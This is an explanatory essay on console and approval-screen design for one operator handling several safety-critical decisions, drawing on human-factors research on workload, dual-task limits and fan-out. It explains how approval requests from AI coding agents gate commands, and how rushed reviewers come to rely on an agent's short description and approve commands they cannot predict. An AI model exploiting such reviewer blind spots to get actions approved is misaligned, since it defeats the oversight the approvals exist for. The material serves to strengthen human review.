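# Interfaces that let one operator handle several safety-critical controls

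## The operator's job and the limits of attention

In many workplaces one person is responsible for several controls, any of which can cause serious harm if used wrongly, late or not at all. Suppose the night operator of a small chemical plant runs everything from one console. The temperature in a reactor is climbing, and she has about a minute to open a cooling valve. At the loading bay, a tanker has stopped filling short of its load. The driver wants her to override the overfill protection, and the bay will shut down automatically in a minute if nobody responds. The server that records the plant's readings is also running out of disk space, and her trend displays will freeze if no space is freed within a minute. An AI agent that looks after the server has proposed a command to delete old log files, and the screen gives her two buttons, Yes and No.

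None of these is hard on its own, but if each takes 25 seconds to look into and settle, the three together take 75 seconds, and she has 60. She will either give one answer late or cut a check short.

A safety-critical control is a control or approval, such as a valve, an override or a Yes button, whose wrong or late use can cause serious or irreversible harm. The operator is whoever must notice, decide and act, whether the system is a plant, a vehicle or an AI agent. For safety-critical tasks in general, *Managing human reliability*, guidance from Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum, advises managers to prevent errors, detect early those that still happen, and limit their consequences. An interface can make each of these easier or harder.

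### Supervisory control and the approval request

In supervisory control, automation runs the plant while the operator sets targets, watches, and steps in when something looks wrong. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) defines the term in a strict and a broad sense. In the strict sense, a person sets the starting conditions for a computer, adjusts it now and then, and receives information from it, while the computer closes the control loop by reading a sensor, acting on the process, then reading the sensor again and correcting. The broad sense also covers a computer that only condenses data for a display, or turns a short command into detailed actions, without immediate feedback. The operator may be unable to tell which kind of system she has, since she sees and does everything through the computer.

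The operator works in a cycle of five steps. She plans, instructs the computer, monitors what it does (with small adjustments), intervenes where necessary, and learns something that improves the next plan. The monitoring loop repeats quickly, while the loop from learning back to planning can take much longer. In Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example of intervention, a lift operator sees a passenger coming and presses "door open", which stops the automatic closing and reopens the door.

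An AI agent is a language-model system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as files, email or a command line. It arguably meets even the strict definition, because it runs a command, reads the output and picks the next command. In an approval request, the agent or the system around it pauses to ask a person to allow or refuse a proposed action. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for agent developers, describes how this works. When the model selects a tool that needs approval, the software records an interruption instead of running the tool and returns a saved state. It continues from that state after the decision.

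The lift operator chose when to intervene, but the software determines when an approval request appears, and the person may be in the middle of something else.

### A valve and a command

Whether turning a valve or approving a command, an operator has little time and only partial information, and an error can have serious consequences. HPOG's *Human error and non compliance*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, gives an example that involves no computer. A tanker driver expects to load 4,500 litres, but loading stops at 3,400. The compartment may already have held some product, although he checked the sight glasses beforehand, or the overfill probe may be faulty, or the pump may have failed. He cannot know which without further checks, and the danger is that he overrides the protection without making them.

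A person looking at an approval request is often in the driver's position. In Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, a typical prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command and a few options, including one that allows similar commands from then on. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Let the Agent Do It?* that the person has to judge from this both what the operation will do and whether it fits the task they delegated. Even an ordinary deletion may not be part of that task.

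The effect of opening a cooling valve is easier to predict and check than the effect of running a command. The valve may stick, and the plant may behave unexpectedly, but the operator knows what the valve is for and has a gauge that will show whether it worked. A command's effect can depend on things the screen doesn't show. Claude Code treats the command that changes directory as harmless, along with the read-only forms of git, a program that tracks versions of files. But in its manual mode it asks for approval when a command line moves to a different directory and then runs git there, because git can execute scripts stored in the new directory. It also asks when certain commands contain an unprotected wildcard. The shell replaces a wildcard with the names of matching files, and a file with an unlucky or malicious name could turn a search into a deletion.

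According to the same documentation, Claude Code asks for approval whenever it cannot fully parse a command or the command is longer than 10,000 characters. This default is sensible, but it means that some of the commands a person has to review are ones the software could not fully parse.

The gap is even wider for people who do not write software. Yan (2026) observes in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that they must judge consequences such as spending, publishing or deleting across tools whose technical names do not describe those consequences. No central authority verifies that a tool's description covers everything the tool does. Sheridan and Hennessy regard the ability to predict the consequences of an action as fundamental to control. By that standard, someone who approves a command without being able to predict its effect has little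 control.

Deadlines also differ between controls. A paused agent can often wait, since developers can store its state and resume the run later, but a hot reactor keeps heating. An approval request becomes urgent when the surrounding situation is urgent, such as a disk about to fill, or when the system sets a time limit. For authorised cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to "fail closed" if the review times out, which means treating no response as a refusal. Nobody can apply that rule to the cooling valve, because a missed response there is dangerous.

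### Workload and situation awareness

Workload is the ratio of what the tasks demand to what the operator can give at that moment, so the same tasks can be manageable at the start of a shift and too much at the end. Counting alarms or requests therefore gives only a rough idea of workload, and testers have to measure it in people doing the job. Sheridan and Hennessy conjecture that workload grows with the number of translations the operator must make in her head, from signal to meaning and from rule to action. She has little to translate when a label reads "reactor 2 cooling", but a lot when she is shown a line of shell syntax, even if the right answer is simply yes.

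Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what is going on. The engineer Mica Endsley divides it into three levels, which the review *Physiological sensing for situational awareness* summarises as perception, comprehension and projection. The night operator perceives that the reactor is at 94 degrees and rising. She comprehends that the cooling has fallen behind, because this batch should be at 80 by now. She projects that the reaction will run away in about a minute.

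Each level can fail even when the one below it succeeds. The operator can read every word of the agent's proposed command (perception) and know that it deletes files older than thirty days (comprehension) without anticipating that tomorrow's incident investigation will need those files. Displaying the command in larger type would improve only her perception of it.

Sheridan and Hennessy accept that nobody can be aware of every event in a supervised system at once, because the system is complex and partly runs itself. Their ideal system would provide only the information that suits the decision, in the most understandable form. This is a demanding requirement, since every extra item competes for the supervisor's time. The system would also alert the supervisor to conditions that may need attention, and either suggest courses of action or show the likely results of each.

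### Slips, mistakes and automation bias

A slip is an error in which a person intends the right action but carries out the wrong one. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives the examples of pressing the wrong button and reading the wrong gauge. *Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances*, from its Irish counterpart, HSA, adds moving a switch up rather than down. In a mistake, the person does the wrong thing believing it to be right. The night operator makes a slip if she means to press No but presses Yes. She makes a mistake if she reads the command, wrongly concludes that it affects only old logs, and presses Yes on purpose.

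Slips and mistakes need different remedies. Slips happen to skilled people doing familiar tasks because they no longer need to concentrate, and HSE says plainly that training cannot eliminate them. Better design can make them rarer and less harmful. HSE recommends training based on good procedures to prevent mistakes, but training is not enough for approval requests, because even a well-trained reviewer will misjudge a command if the screen leaves out a crucial fact.

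HSE groups lapses, such as forgetting a step, with slips, and treats violations separately, as deliberate departures from a rule. An operator who knows she should read each command in full but clicks through to save time commits a violation. HSE regards most violations as well-meaning and often traces them to badly designed tasks. It also warns that real cases do not always fit neatly into one category.

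Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of searching for information oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article about hiring software, quotes in full the definition by Mosier and colleagues, which names two resulting errors. In an omission error, people fail to notice a problem because the automation did not detect it. In a commission error, they follow an automated instruction that is wrong. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a clinician makes an omission error by overlooking a dangerous prescription because no alert appeared, and a commission error by changing a correct prescription because of a false alert. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes automation bias as clinicians accepting the system's guidance and no longer looking for evidence to confirm it.

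On an approval screen, the operator's cue may be the agent's own one-line description of a command. "Remove old logs" is easier to read than the command beneath it, and an operator in a hurry may approve the command based on the description alone. Whether they do so depends on how trustworthy the agent seems. Sheridan and Hennessy argue that, with automation generally, the operator's behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system seems, which may be quite different from how trustworthy it is.

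### Sensitivity and criterion

Every approval request ends in one of four ways, depending on whether the case was dangerous and whether the person approved it.

| | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous case** | Missed danger: the agent deletes records that someone still needs | Correct refusal: the records survive |
| **Safe case** | Correct approval: the task goes on | False alarm: harmless work stops |

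Yan uses a similar grid for a simulated agent's actions, dividing them into those the assigned task required and those that went beyond it, which Yan calls overreach. The two grids don't match exactly, because an agent can do exactly what its user asked and still damage something if the request was unwise.

Two separate properties of the reviewer determine how the cases spread over the cells. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer tells dangerous cases from safe ones. The criterion is how readily the reviewer refuses. Signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that deals with such judgements, has formulas for calculating both from *H*, the share of dangerous cases the reviewer refuses, and *F*, the share of safe cases the reviewer refuses.

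*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *d′* is sensitivity, *c* is the criterion, and *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A higher *c* means a reviewer who is slower to refuse. (The formulas assume that safe and dangerous cases produce impressions of danger that follow bell curves of equal width, which is a simplification.)

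In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, a prevalence of 1%. A reviewer refuses 8 of the 10 dangerous requests and 99 of the 990 safe ones, which gives a *d′* of about 2.1 and a *c* of about 0.2. Then a manager complains about delays. The reviewer becomes readier to approve requests, and false alarms, or refusals of safe requests, fall to about 10. If the reviewer's sensitivity, the ability to tell dangerous requests from safe ones, has stayed the same, the formulas imply that *c* has risen to about 1.3 and the reviewer now stops only about 4 of the 10 dangerous requests. The unsafe approval rate, meaning the share of dangerous requests that the reviewer approves, has then risen from 20% to about 58%.

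Neither row of the table is enough on its own. A reviewer who refuses everything has an unsafe approval rate of zero but no ability to tell safe cases from unsafe ones. A redesign that reduces unsafe approvals may have given reviewers better evidence, or it may only have made them nervous, in which case false alarms also rise.

### Three ways to fail

HSE lists among the common pitfalls the assumption that an operator will always be present, detect a problem and immediately take appropriate action, and each part of that assumption can fail independently.

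The operator may never notice the agent's request. *Cognitive States Matter*, an article on design for drivers, lists the usual causes of such failures: distraction, high workload, attention narrowed to one thing, information that was available but not where the person was looking, and unclearly displayed information. If the request is hidden behind the reactor display, the operator won't see it, however it is worded.

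The operator may also notice a demand too late. She has to notice it, finish what she is already doing, understand the demand, decide and act, all early enough for the action to take effect before the deadline. The time a demand spends waiting for her attention is easy to forget. People have only a limited ability to make two decisions at once, so a demand that needs ten seconds of thought can still miss a one-minute deadline if it arrives behind two others.

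The operator may also notice the agent's request in time but respond wrongly, through a slip, a mistake or automation bias. Preventing one failure can make another more likely. A loud alarm draws her attention to the request but may break her concentration while she is choosing between two valves. A confirmation step may catch a slip on the override but use up the seconds she needed to act on the reactor.

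The designer therefore starts by listing the critical decisions and identifying those that can arise at the same time, then calculates how much one operator can handle and checks the figure against workplaces where one operator already does this. Next, the designer plans the console, deciding where the controls go, what may interrupt the operator and in what order, and how to guard actions that nobody can undo. If the operator supervises AI agents, the designer also decides which actions need approval, what the reviewer must see, and how to keep approval from becoming automatic. The designer then tests whether real operators can do the job and, if they cannot, goes back to the list of critical decisions.

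## Listing the critical decisions and finding which ones collide

The list of critical decisions comes from a task analysis, which breaks a job into goals, the tasks that serve each goal and the steps within each task. The analyst starts with the written procedures and the alarm list, then sits with operators while they work and asks what they are looking at, what they are deciding and what would change their minds. Incident reports and the logs of an AI agent's past requests usually add decisions that no procedure mentions. The analyst keeps only the safety-critical steps, since most steps, such as noting down a reading, can go wrong without much harm.

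### What to record

The analyst records six things for each critical decision. In this example, the night operator from before has a worse night, when the reactor is heating faster and the deadlines differ.

| | A: agent's delete command | B: cooling valve | C: tanker override |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Approval request on the screen | High-temperature alarm | Call from the driver |
| **Information needed** | Which files, and who still needs them | Temperature trend, expected temperature for this batch | Probe status, what the tanker held before loading |
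| **Time available** | 60 s | 30 s | 40 s |
| **Time required** | 20 s | 15 s | 25 s |
| **Consequence of error** | Records lost for good | Reactor keeps heating | Tanker overflows |
| **Consequence of delay** | Trend displays freeze | Runaway reaction | Bay shuts itself down |

The time available for a decision is the time until the harm occurs minus the time the action takes to work. If the reaction will run away 50 seconds after the alarm, and cooling takes 20 seconds to have an effect, the operator has 30 seconds. The time required starts when the signal appears and ends when she has finished acting, so it includes noticing the signal and finding the right screen. It should come from timing real operators. A typical time is the wrong figure to use because she will exceed it in about half of runs. A time that nine out of ten runs stay under is safer.

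Error and delay need separate rows because their consequences can differ greatly. A wrong answer to the tanker driver may cause a spill, while a late one only stops the loading. With the valve, a late decision is as bad as a wrong one. The table also shows that one decision can interfere with another, since frozen trend displays would leave the operator without information she needs for the reactor.

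### Which decisions can arise together

The analyst then checks whether each pair of decisions could be pending at the same time. Any two decisions can overlap unless something prevents it, such as operators using a valve only when the loading bay is closed. How often they overlap depends mostly on whether they share a cause.

Suppose the reactor alarm and the tanker call each come once in a twelve-hour shift, at random moments, and each stays open for a minute. They overlap if they start within a minute of each other, which has a probability of about 2 × 60 / 43,200, or one shift in 360. Now suppose that a dip in the power supply stops the cooling pump and also trips the overfill probe, and that this happens in one shift out of 50. Collisions are now about seven times as frequent from that cause alone, and they come at a moment when other things are probably going wrong too. An analyst who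 multiplies separate probabilities will miss this. (How often decisions queue up over a whole shift is a further calculation.)

For each group of decisions that can coincide, the analyst draws a timeline with a bar for each decision, running from its trigger to its deadline, and marks on each bar how much of that time the operator needs. Some timeline methods add a penalty to the workload score wherever two tasks overlap. Others try to predict which tasks people can combine, which requires a theory of what happens when someone does two things at once.

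### Why two decisions rarely run in parallel

In one kind of laboratory experiment, a person hears a tone and presses a button according to its pitch. At almost the same moment, some digits appear, and the person has to name the highest. The experimenter varies the gap between the two signals and times both responses. *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks* (Pashler, 1994) reviews several decades of such experiments. The first response often takes about as long as usual, but the second gets slower as the gap shrinks, often by hundreds of milliseconds. At short gaps, each millisecond taken off the gap adds nearly a millisecond to the second response.

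Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period, by analogy with the pause a nerve cell needs after firing. It appears when people respond with a hand and an eye movement, a hand and the voice, or the voice and a foot, so physical interference between two fingers can't be the only cause.

Pashler's explanation is a bottleneck. Each task has a stage of perceiving the signal, a stage of choosing the response and a stage of carrying it out, and the middle stage can serve only one task at a time. If *p*, *s* and *m* are the durations of the three stages and *g* is the gap between the signals, the second response time is

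*RT*₂ = max(*p*₁ + *s*₁ − *g*, *p*₂) + *s*₂ + *m*₂

The second choice cannot start until its own signal has registered and the first choice has finished. When the gap *g* is short, the first choice delays the second, so *RT*₂ rises by as much as *g* falls, as in the experiments.

Pashler compares this to a bank with one teller. If the first customer dawdles at the window, both customers leave late, but if he dawdles afterwards to count his money, only he does. The second customer can fill in her deposit slip slowly while she waits without leaving any later. Experiments support all three predictions. When Pashler and Christian had people answer the first signal with three keypresses instead of one, that response took 489 milliseconds longer to complete, but the second was delayed by only 64. A fainter second signal adds less delay when the gap between signals is short, because people can decipher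 it while they wait. A more awkward rule for choosing the second response adds the same delay at every gap.

The bottleneck also applies to retrieving things from memory, but not to simple watching. In one of Pashler's experiments, people searched a brief display for a green T among green Os and red Ts almost as accurately when they were also responding to a tone. The operator can therefore probably watch the reactor temperature and notice a jump while she thinks about the tanker, but she probably can't work out what to do about both at once.

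A delay of a few tenths of a second would not by itself make an operator miss a 30-second deadline. For a console, it matters more that people make choices one at a time, because a 25-second decision contains many small choices and acts of remembering. There is less evidence that this limit applies to such longer thinking. Pashler mentions only informal studies, in which silently subtracting sevens interfered dramatically with choosing responses.

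### Structural or strategic?

Researchers still disagree about whether people can't make two choices at once (the structural view, which Pashler favours) or can but choose to make them one at a time (the strategic view). Meyer and Kieras argue in *A computational theory of executive cognitive processes and multiple-task performance* (1997) that people can apply separate sets of rules simultaneously. The usual experimental instructions, which stress a fast answer to the first signal, may encourage people to delay the second task.

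Some evidence supports this. Schumacher and colleagues reported in *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance* that, after fairly modest practice, at least some participants could do two tasks together with almost no loss. *A Bottleneck Model of Set-Specific Capture* cites work in which the delay disappeared when experimenters told people to complete both tasks at the same time.

Other results suggest a structural limit. When Pashler asked people to treat two tasks as equally important, some gave both answers together in a fixed rhythm, but most still answered one clearly before the other. He accepts that a single study can't rule out sharing. *On the localization of reward effects in overlapping dual tasks* found that money did not make people choose responses in parallel either. The psychologist Torsten Schubert and his colleagues had people repeat a pair of tasks over up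 to 12 days. According to Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade magazine, the participants became faster and stopped making errors, but the underlying processes did not run fully in parallel. Practice can hide a bottleneck without removing it, because two choices rarely interfere with each other once each takes very little time.

The capacity-sharing models in *Advancing an account of hierarchical dual-task control* take a middle position, in which people divide a limited capacity between two choices, so that both advance at once but more slowly. Sharing would not help the operator much. If two decisions take 20 seconds each and she splits her capacity evenly, both finish after 40 seconds. If she takes them in turn, the first finishes after 20 seconds and the second still finishes after 40.

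Whether or not people can ever make two decisions at once, a console designer should assume that operators make them one at a time. The best examples of time sharing, where people do two tasks at once, involve simple tasks with fixed rules that people have repeated many times. No operator practises handling a runaway reactor and a suspicious delete command together hundreds of times. *Multi-tasking costs in triple-task performance despite dual-task preparation* also reports that performance still suffers with three tasks even when people have prepared for two.

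This assumption is slightly pessimistic. In *Is multitasking efficient?*, Jung, Janczyk and colleagues (2026) measured the time from the first signal to the last response in experiments with 18 and 32 people. Overlapping the tasks took less total time than doing them strictly one after the other. In their illustration, two 500-millisecond tasks take 1,000 milliseconds in sequence, but 750 if the second signal comes 50 milliseconds after the first and the bottleneck delays the second response by 200. This saving is possible because perceiving and moving can overlap with other stages. The operator may save a little in the same way by starting to read the next request while her hand is still on the valve control. But she has less to gain during judgement, which takes up most of a 25-second decision.

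### Different senses, same judgement

Some pairs of tasks do combine better than others. Wickens, in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, explains this with multiple resource theory, which holds that people draw on several limited mental resources and that tasks interfere more when they need the same ones. He distinguishes tasks along four dimensions:

- the stage of processing, with perceiving and thinking on one side and choosing and carrying out an action on the other
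- the code, which is spatial or verbal
- the sense, which is sight or hearing
- within sight, focal vision for reading and recognising things or ambient vision for orientation and movement

The theory predicts that an operator will handle a spoken message and a visual display better than two visual displays. But using two senses only helps her perceive the messages. Once she has heard the driver and read the agent's command, she has to judge both without that help. If both messages are in words, they also compete for verbal resources. Wickens regards the single bottleneck as a version of his theory in which the resource for selecting responses is very scarce.

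He also gives a simple score for a pair of tasks. Each task gets 0 if it is automatic, 1 if easy and 2 if difficult, and the pair gets one more point for each dimension on which both tasks need the same resource, so totals run from 0 to 8. Two difficult written requests on one screen would score 8. If the system reads one of them aloud, the two no longer share a sense or focal vision, and the score falls to 6, which is still high.

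In a driving simulator, Horrey and Wickens tested a slightly modified version of this score in nine conditions, combining three levels of road difficulty with three ways of presenting a second task. The score accounted for 98% of the variation in how much the second task slowed drivers' responses to unexpected hazards, and 92% of the variation in how much the second task itself suffered. It predicted lane keeping poorly, partly because drivers protected their steering and partly because that version left out ambient vision. Nine conditions is also a small sample. Wickens says the model predicts relative differences between designs, not whether a given level of performance is acceptable. The score also doesn't show which of two tasks will suffer. A designer can use it to compare two layouts, but needs measured times to know whether the operator will meet a deadline.

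### How much the number of options matters

Designers often cite Hick's law when they estimate how long a choice takes. It says that reaction time grows with uncertainty:

*T* = *a* + *b* × *H*

Here *a* and *b* are constants that experimenters measure, and *H* is the uncertainty in bits. For *n* equally likely options, *H* = log₂ *n*. When the options have different probabilities *pᵢ*, *H* = Σ *pᵢ* log₂(1/*pᵢ*). Hick used ten lamps, each with its own key, and pressed the key for whichever lamp lit up. *How Relevant is Hick's Law for HCI?* (Liu, Gori and colleagues, 2020) puts the slope in his experiment at about 200 milliseconds per bit. At that rate, going from two equally likely options to eight adds two bits, or about 0.4 seconds.

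That is tiny compared with a 25-second decision. The law holds for simple tasks between about one and four bits, but it is unclear how well it holds when people have to do much real deciding. Practice reduces the slope, which in one study fell from 73 to 23 milliseconds per bit over two months. A close match between signal and response also reduces it. When people rested their fingers on vibrating keys and pressed whichever one moved, the number of keys made almost no difference to how fast they responded.

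Liu and colleagues also argue that, under Hick's law, splitting a long menu into short ones makes choosing slower, although the law is often cited to recommend it. One menu of eight options takes *a* + 3*b*. A menu of two followed by a menu of four takes 2*a* + 3*b*, because the total uncertainty is the same but the person spends the fixed time *a* twice. There may be other good reasons to group options, such as making them easier to find. For an approval request, the operator spends most of the time reading the command and finding out what it will do, and the analyst has to time that directly.

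### Switching and forgetting

An operator who alternates between decisions also loses time switching. The psychologist Arthur Jersild showed this in 1927 by having people alternate between two tasks on the same kind of material, such as reading a number aloud and adding six to it. As Pashler recounts, they took hundreds of milliseconds longer per task than when they repeated one task. The delay seems particularly long when the same signal calls for different responses. This can happen on a console if a reading of 94 degrees means "open the valve" for one reactor and "do nothing" for the one beside it.

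Jersild's participants had everything they needed in front of them, but an operator who turns from the reactor to the tanker has to find another display, recall what the driver said and work out what has changed since. This switch can take seconds, and the time depends on the console, so the analyst should time the switches as well as the decisions.

An operator who postpones a decision may also forget it. She tells the driver to wait, deals with the reactor, and then has nothing to remind her that he is still there. This kind of error, called a lapse, is most likely when the first problem is absorbing. Pashler concludes that holding something in mind makes it harder to prepare fully for another task, so trying hard to remember the driver could leave her less prepared for the reactor. The interface should therefore keep every postponed decision in view, with the time it has left. Resuming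 a half-finished task is a separate problem that belongs with the design of interruptions.

### Three decisions in one minute

Suppose that A, B and C from the table arise at the same moment. Together they take exactly 60 seconds, and the last deadline is at 60 seconds. The operator can meet all three deadlines, but only in the order B, C, A. If she starts with A or C, she will miss B's deadline, and if she handles A second, she will miss C's.

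The general rule is to take the decision with the nearest deadline first. If all the decisions are open from the start and the operator finishes each one before starting the next, this order meets every deadline whenever any order can. Suppose she meets every deadline but makes one decision just before another that is due earlier. If she swaps them, the one due earlier finishes sooner. The other finishes when the pair used to finish, which was before the earlier deadline, so it is still on time. She can repeat such swaps until the decisions are in deadline order, and none becomes late.

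Now add five seconds of reorientation at each switch.

| Order | Time required | Deadline | Finished, no switching time | Finished, 5 s per switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: cooling valve | 15 s | 30 s | 15 s | 15 s |
| C: tanker override | 25 s | 40 s | 40 s | 45 s (5 s late) |
| A: delete command | 20 s | 60 s | 60 s | 70 s (10 s late) |

No other order helps, because B and C are both due within 40 seconds and take 45 with one switch between them. The operator has done nothing wrong and may be as fast as anyone could be, but the job as designed takes longer than the time available. Telling her to work faster would mostly encourage her to skip checks, and the check she is most likely to skip may be the one on the tanker.

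### What to do when they do not fit

The designer can remove a decision, but removing A would still leave the operator finishing C five seconds late. If the designer removes C instead, the operator finishes B after 15 seconds and A after 40. C is also the easiest to give up here, because the bay shuts itself down if nobody answers, and a stopped delivery is much better than a spill. The plant could have the bay reject overrides automatically while a reactor alarm is active, so that the operator wouldn't have to work out during an emergency which decision she can ignore.

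Automating B also works. If the cooling valve opens by itself at a set temperature, she finishes C after 25 seconds and A after 50. She will want to confirm that the valve has opened, but she has time only if the check takes no more than five seconds. If she spends five seconds on the check and then switches to C, she finishes C at 35 seconds and A at 60.

The AI agent's request is often the easiest place to gain time. The disk filled gradually, so the agent could have asked an hour earlier, when nothing else was happening. A would then no longer collide with the other decisions, but C would still need five more seconds. Those could come from a longer delay before the bay shuts down, or from a display that shows the probe status and loading history together and cuts the time C takes to 20 seconds. Sounding the reactor alarm five seconds before the driver's call would also help. The operator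 would then finish B ten seconds after the call and C, including the time to switch, 40 seconds after it, just in time.

The last choice is to add a person. If a colleague takes C, the operator finishes B and A within 40 seconds. The colleague has 15 seconds to notice the call and reach a screen before starting the 25 seconds of work, so they need to be awake and near a screen. The two also need to agree before the shift who answers the loading bay, or each may leave the driver to the other.

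## Calculating how much one operator can handle

A timeline shows whether an operator can meet one particular set of deadlines. The designer also has to decide how many machines or agents to give her for a whole shift, without knowing which ones will need her or when. Research on people who control several robots offers a simple formula for this, and queueing theory offers another, but both can give an answer that is far too high.

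### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of machines or agents that one operator can handle effectively. The computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed estimating it from two durations. Neglect time (*NT*) is how long the operator can leave a machine alone before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time (*IT*) is how long the operator must spend on it to restore acceptable performance, including working out what is wrong.

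A machine that has just had her attention runs alone for *NT*. In that time she can deal with others, and *NT*/*IT* of them fit into the gap. Counting the first machine as well gives

*FO* = *NT*/*IT* + 1

Suppose a robot runs for 270 seconds before it needs help, and the operator takes 30 seconds to help it. In those 270 seconds she can help nine others, so she can handle ten in total. But ten robots leave her no spare time, so this works only if each one needs her just as she finishes with the one before.

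### Adding the time machines spend waiting

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that this formula leaves out something important, which is how long machines wait for a person. They distinguish three kinds of waiting:

- interaction wait, while the operator works out a solution and enters it
- queue wait, while she is busy with another machine
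- situation-awareness wait, while she has not noticed that the machine needs her

Interaction wait is already part of *IT*. The queue waits (*WTQ*) and situation-awareness waits (*WTSA*) add up to a total waiting time, *WT*, which goes below the line:

*WT* = Σ *WTQ* + Σ *WTSA*

*FO* = *NT*/(*IT* + *WT*) + 1

If each interaction in the example comes with 60 seconds of waiting, the operator can handle 270/90 + 1 = 4 robots instead of 10.

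The new formula counts the time a robot waits in a queue as if the operator were working on it, although the wait takes up none of her time. Cummings and Mitchell do this because a robot performs below standard while it waits. Their result is therefore an upper limit on how many robots she can keep up to standard, and they don't offer it as an accurate prediction.

The waits also depend on the number of robots. If the designer measured those 60 seconds with ten robots, the queue would be shorter with four, and the operator might manage a fifth robot. It is safer to measure the waits with the number of robots she will have, and again whenever that number changes.

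### Four drones and four displays

Cummings and Mitchell tested how much waiting matters by having 12 people each supervise four simulated military drones. Most of the participants had military or flying experience. The drones flew to their targets on a schedule, and the operator had to replan when a threat appeared, a target changed or a drone failed. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 of these events and one with 13.

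Three people used each of four displays. The simplest was a table of times, and another showed the same schedule as a timeline. A third highlighted upcoming busy periods on the timeline and suggested changes. The most automated display used management by exception, in which the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

Lost situation awareness accounted for 63% of the waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 for waits due to interaction and 35 for waits in queues. Faster controls would not have helped much, because typically the operator had nothing else to do but forgot to fire, leaving a drone circling over its target.

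When Cummings and Mitchell put the measured waits into the formula, the predicted capacity for the busier session fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The 36% drop was under management by exception, where the computer had taken over the most routine actions but operators still failed to notice drones that needed a new plan.

The percentages are rough because only three people used each display, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalising from so few. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), a longer report on the experiment, provides some further support. Operators scored worse the longer their drones waited because of lost situation awareness, with a correlation of −0.89. The correlation was −0.59 for queue waits, and there was no clear relationship for interaction waits. Part of the link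 between waiting and score is built in, because a missed target both lowered the score and added to the waiting time.

### A display that made people plan too far ahead

The display that highlighted busy periods was supposed to help operators spread out their work. If two drones were going to need attention at once, it suggested asking headquarters to postpone one of the targets. In the busier session, operators who used it scored significantly worse than those under management by exception and had the longest waits of any group.

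Mitchell and colleagues blame the way operators used the postponement button. A request made 15 minutes ahead was almost certain to succeed. One made just before the deadline had no chance, but operators kept asking until the last moment. A successful request usually also changed the drone's arrival times at its later targets, so removing one busy period could create another. Meanwhile, operators stopped looking at the map, and some let drones fly through threat areas. Operators with the plain table asked for a delay only when they were about to miss a deadline, and did better than the researchers had expected.

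The extra planning caused little harm in the quieter session, when operators had time to recover. An approval screen could cause the same problem if it forecast the next hour's requests and prompted the reviewer to rearrange them while other requests were already waiting.

Overloaded operators responded in one of two ways. One gave up on one drone, leaving it to circle for more than seven minutes, and kept the others close to plan. Another tried to save all four and did badly with all of them. When he stopped chasing targets with one, he handled the other three much better. A designer can decide before the shift which machine the operator should stop controlling if overloaded, and make sure it stops safely when she does.

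### Utilisation and the 70% ceiling

Utilisation is the share of the operator's time spent on tasks that need action. In the example of the 270-second robots, each robot takes 30 seconds out of every 300, or 10% of her time, so ten robots take 100%. The original fan-out formula therefore gives the number of machines at which utilisation reaches 100%, which is more than anyone should plan for.

Designers often quote a ceiling of about 70%, which would allow seven of those robots. Cummings and Mitchell write that people perform significantly worse above this level. In support, they cite a 2007 paper by Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain on how many autonomous vehicles an operator can supervise, a 1983 book by William Rouse on models of human-machine interaction, and D. K. Schmidt's 1978 queueing analysis of air traffic controllers' workload. These works are a narrow basis for a general rule, and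 none of them is about approving the actions of AI agents. A queueing analysis can show how delays grow as a controller gets busier, but it doesn't measure whether people make more errors at 75% than at 65%.

Later work supports the general idea better than the exact figure. *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010) reports an experiment in which high utilisation went with longer waits caused by inattention. The paper's computer simulation predicted operators' results more accurately once it included this relationship. Machines therefore wait longer for a busy operator than her queue alone would explain, because she also takes longer to notice that they need her.

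A limit of 70 per cent busy time is a reasonable starting point for a trial, but staying below it doesn't make a job safe. The drone operators lost most of their time to problems they hadn't noticed, and neither that time nor time spent watching counts as busy. According to *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, a study of people monitoring automated vehicles, most earlier research mixed monitoring with interaction, and estimates of how many vehicles one person can supervise range from 2 to 12.

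### Does spare capacity help?

In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo had 48 people use simulated robots to search buildings for bombs. Half of the groups also had to clear mines outside. Some people worked alone, and others shared the same robots with a partner.

Each person in a pair controlled over 35% fewer robots than someone working alone. When there were mines to clear as well as bombs, people in pairs also answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander and reported 27% less time pressure. But a pair found only about 30 mines, compared with 28 for a single operator. The gap was probably small because the easy mines ran out. With bombs alone, a pair found about seven, compared with five for a single operator, but that difference is too uncertain to show which arrangement made better use of people. The experiment is good evidence that sharing the work frees attention,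 but only weak evidence that this improves the main work.

Whetten and colleagues then ran a computer simulation of an operator who could handle at most ten robots. Each robot's performance rose steadily while the operator attended to it and fell steadily afterwards. An operator with time to spare could return to a robot before its performance reached the minimum. Total performance peaked when the operator ran five robots, half the maximum. Two operators with five robots each also did better than one with ten, even after losing 20% of their performance to communication.

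The 50% figure is not one to copy, because the simulated operator never made an error or lost time switching between robots, and Whetten and colleagues say that the best amount of spare capacity depends on their assumptions. Still, spare capacity plausibly helps, because it gives an operator time to deal with a machine before it is in trouble, or a reviewer time to look up who uses a file before she lets an agent delete it.

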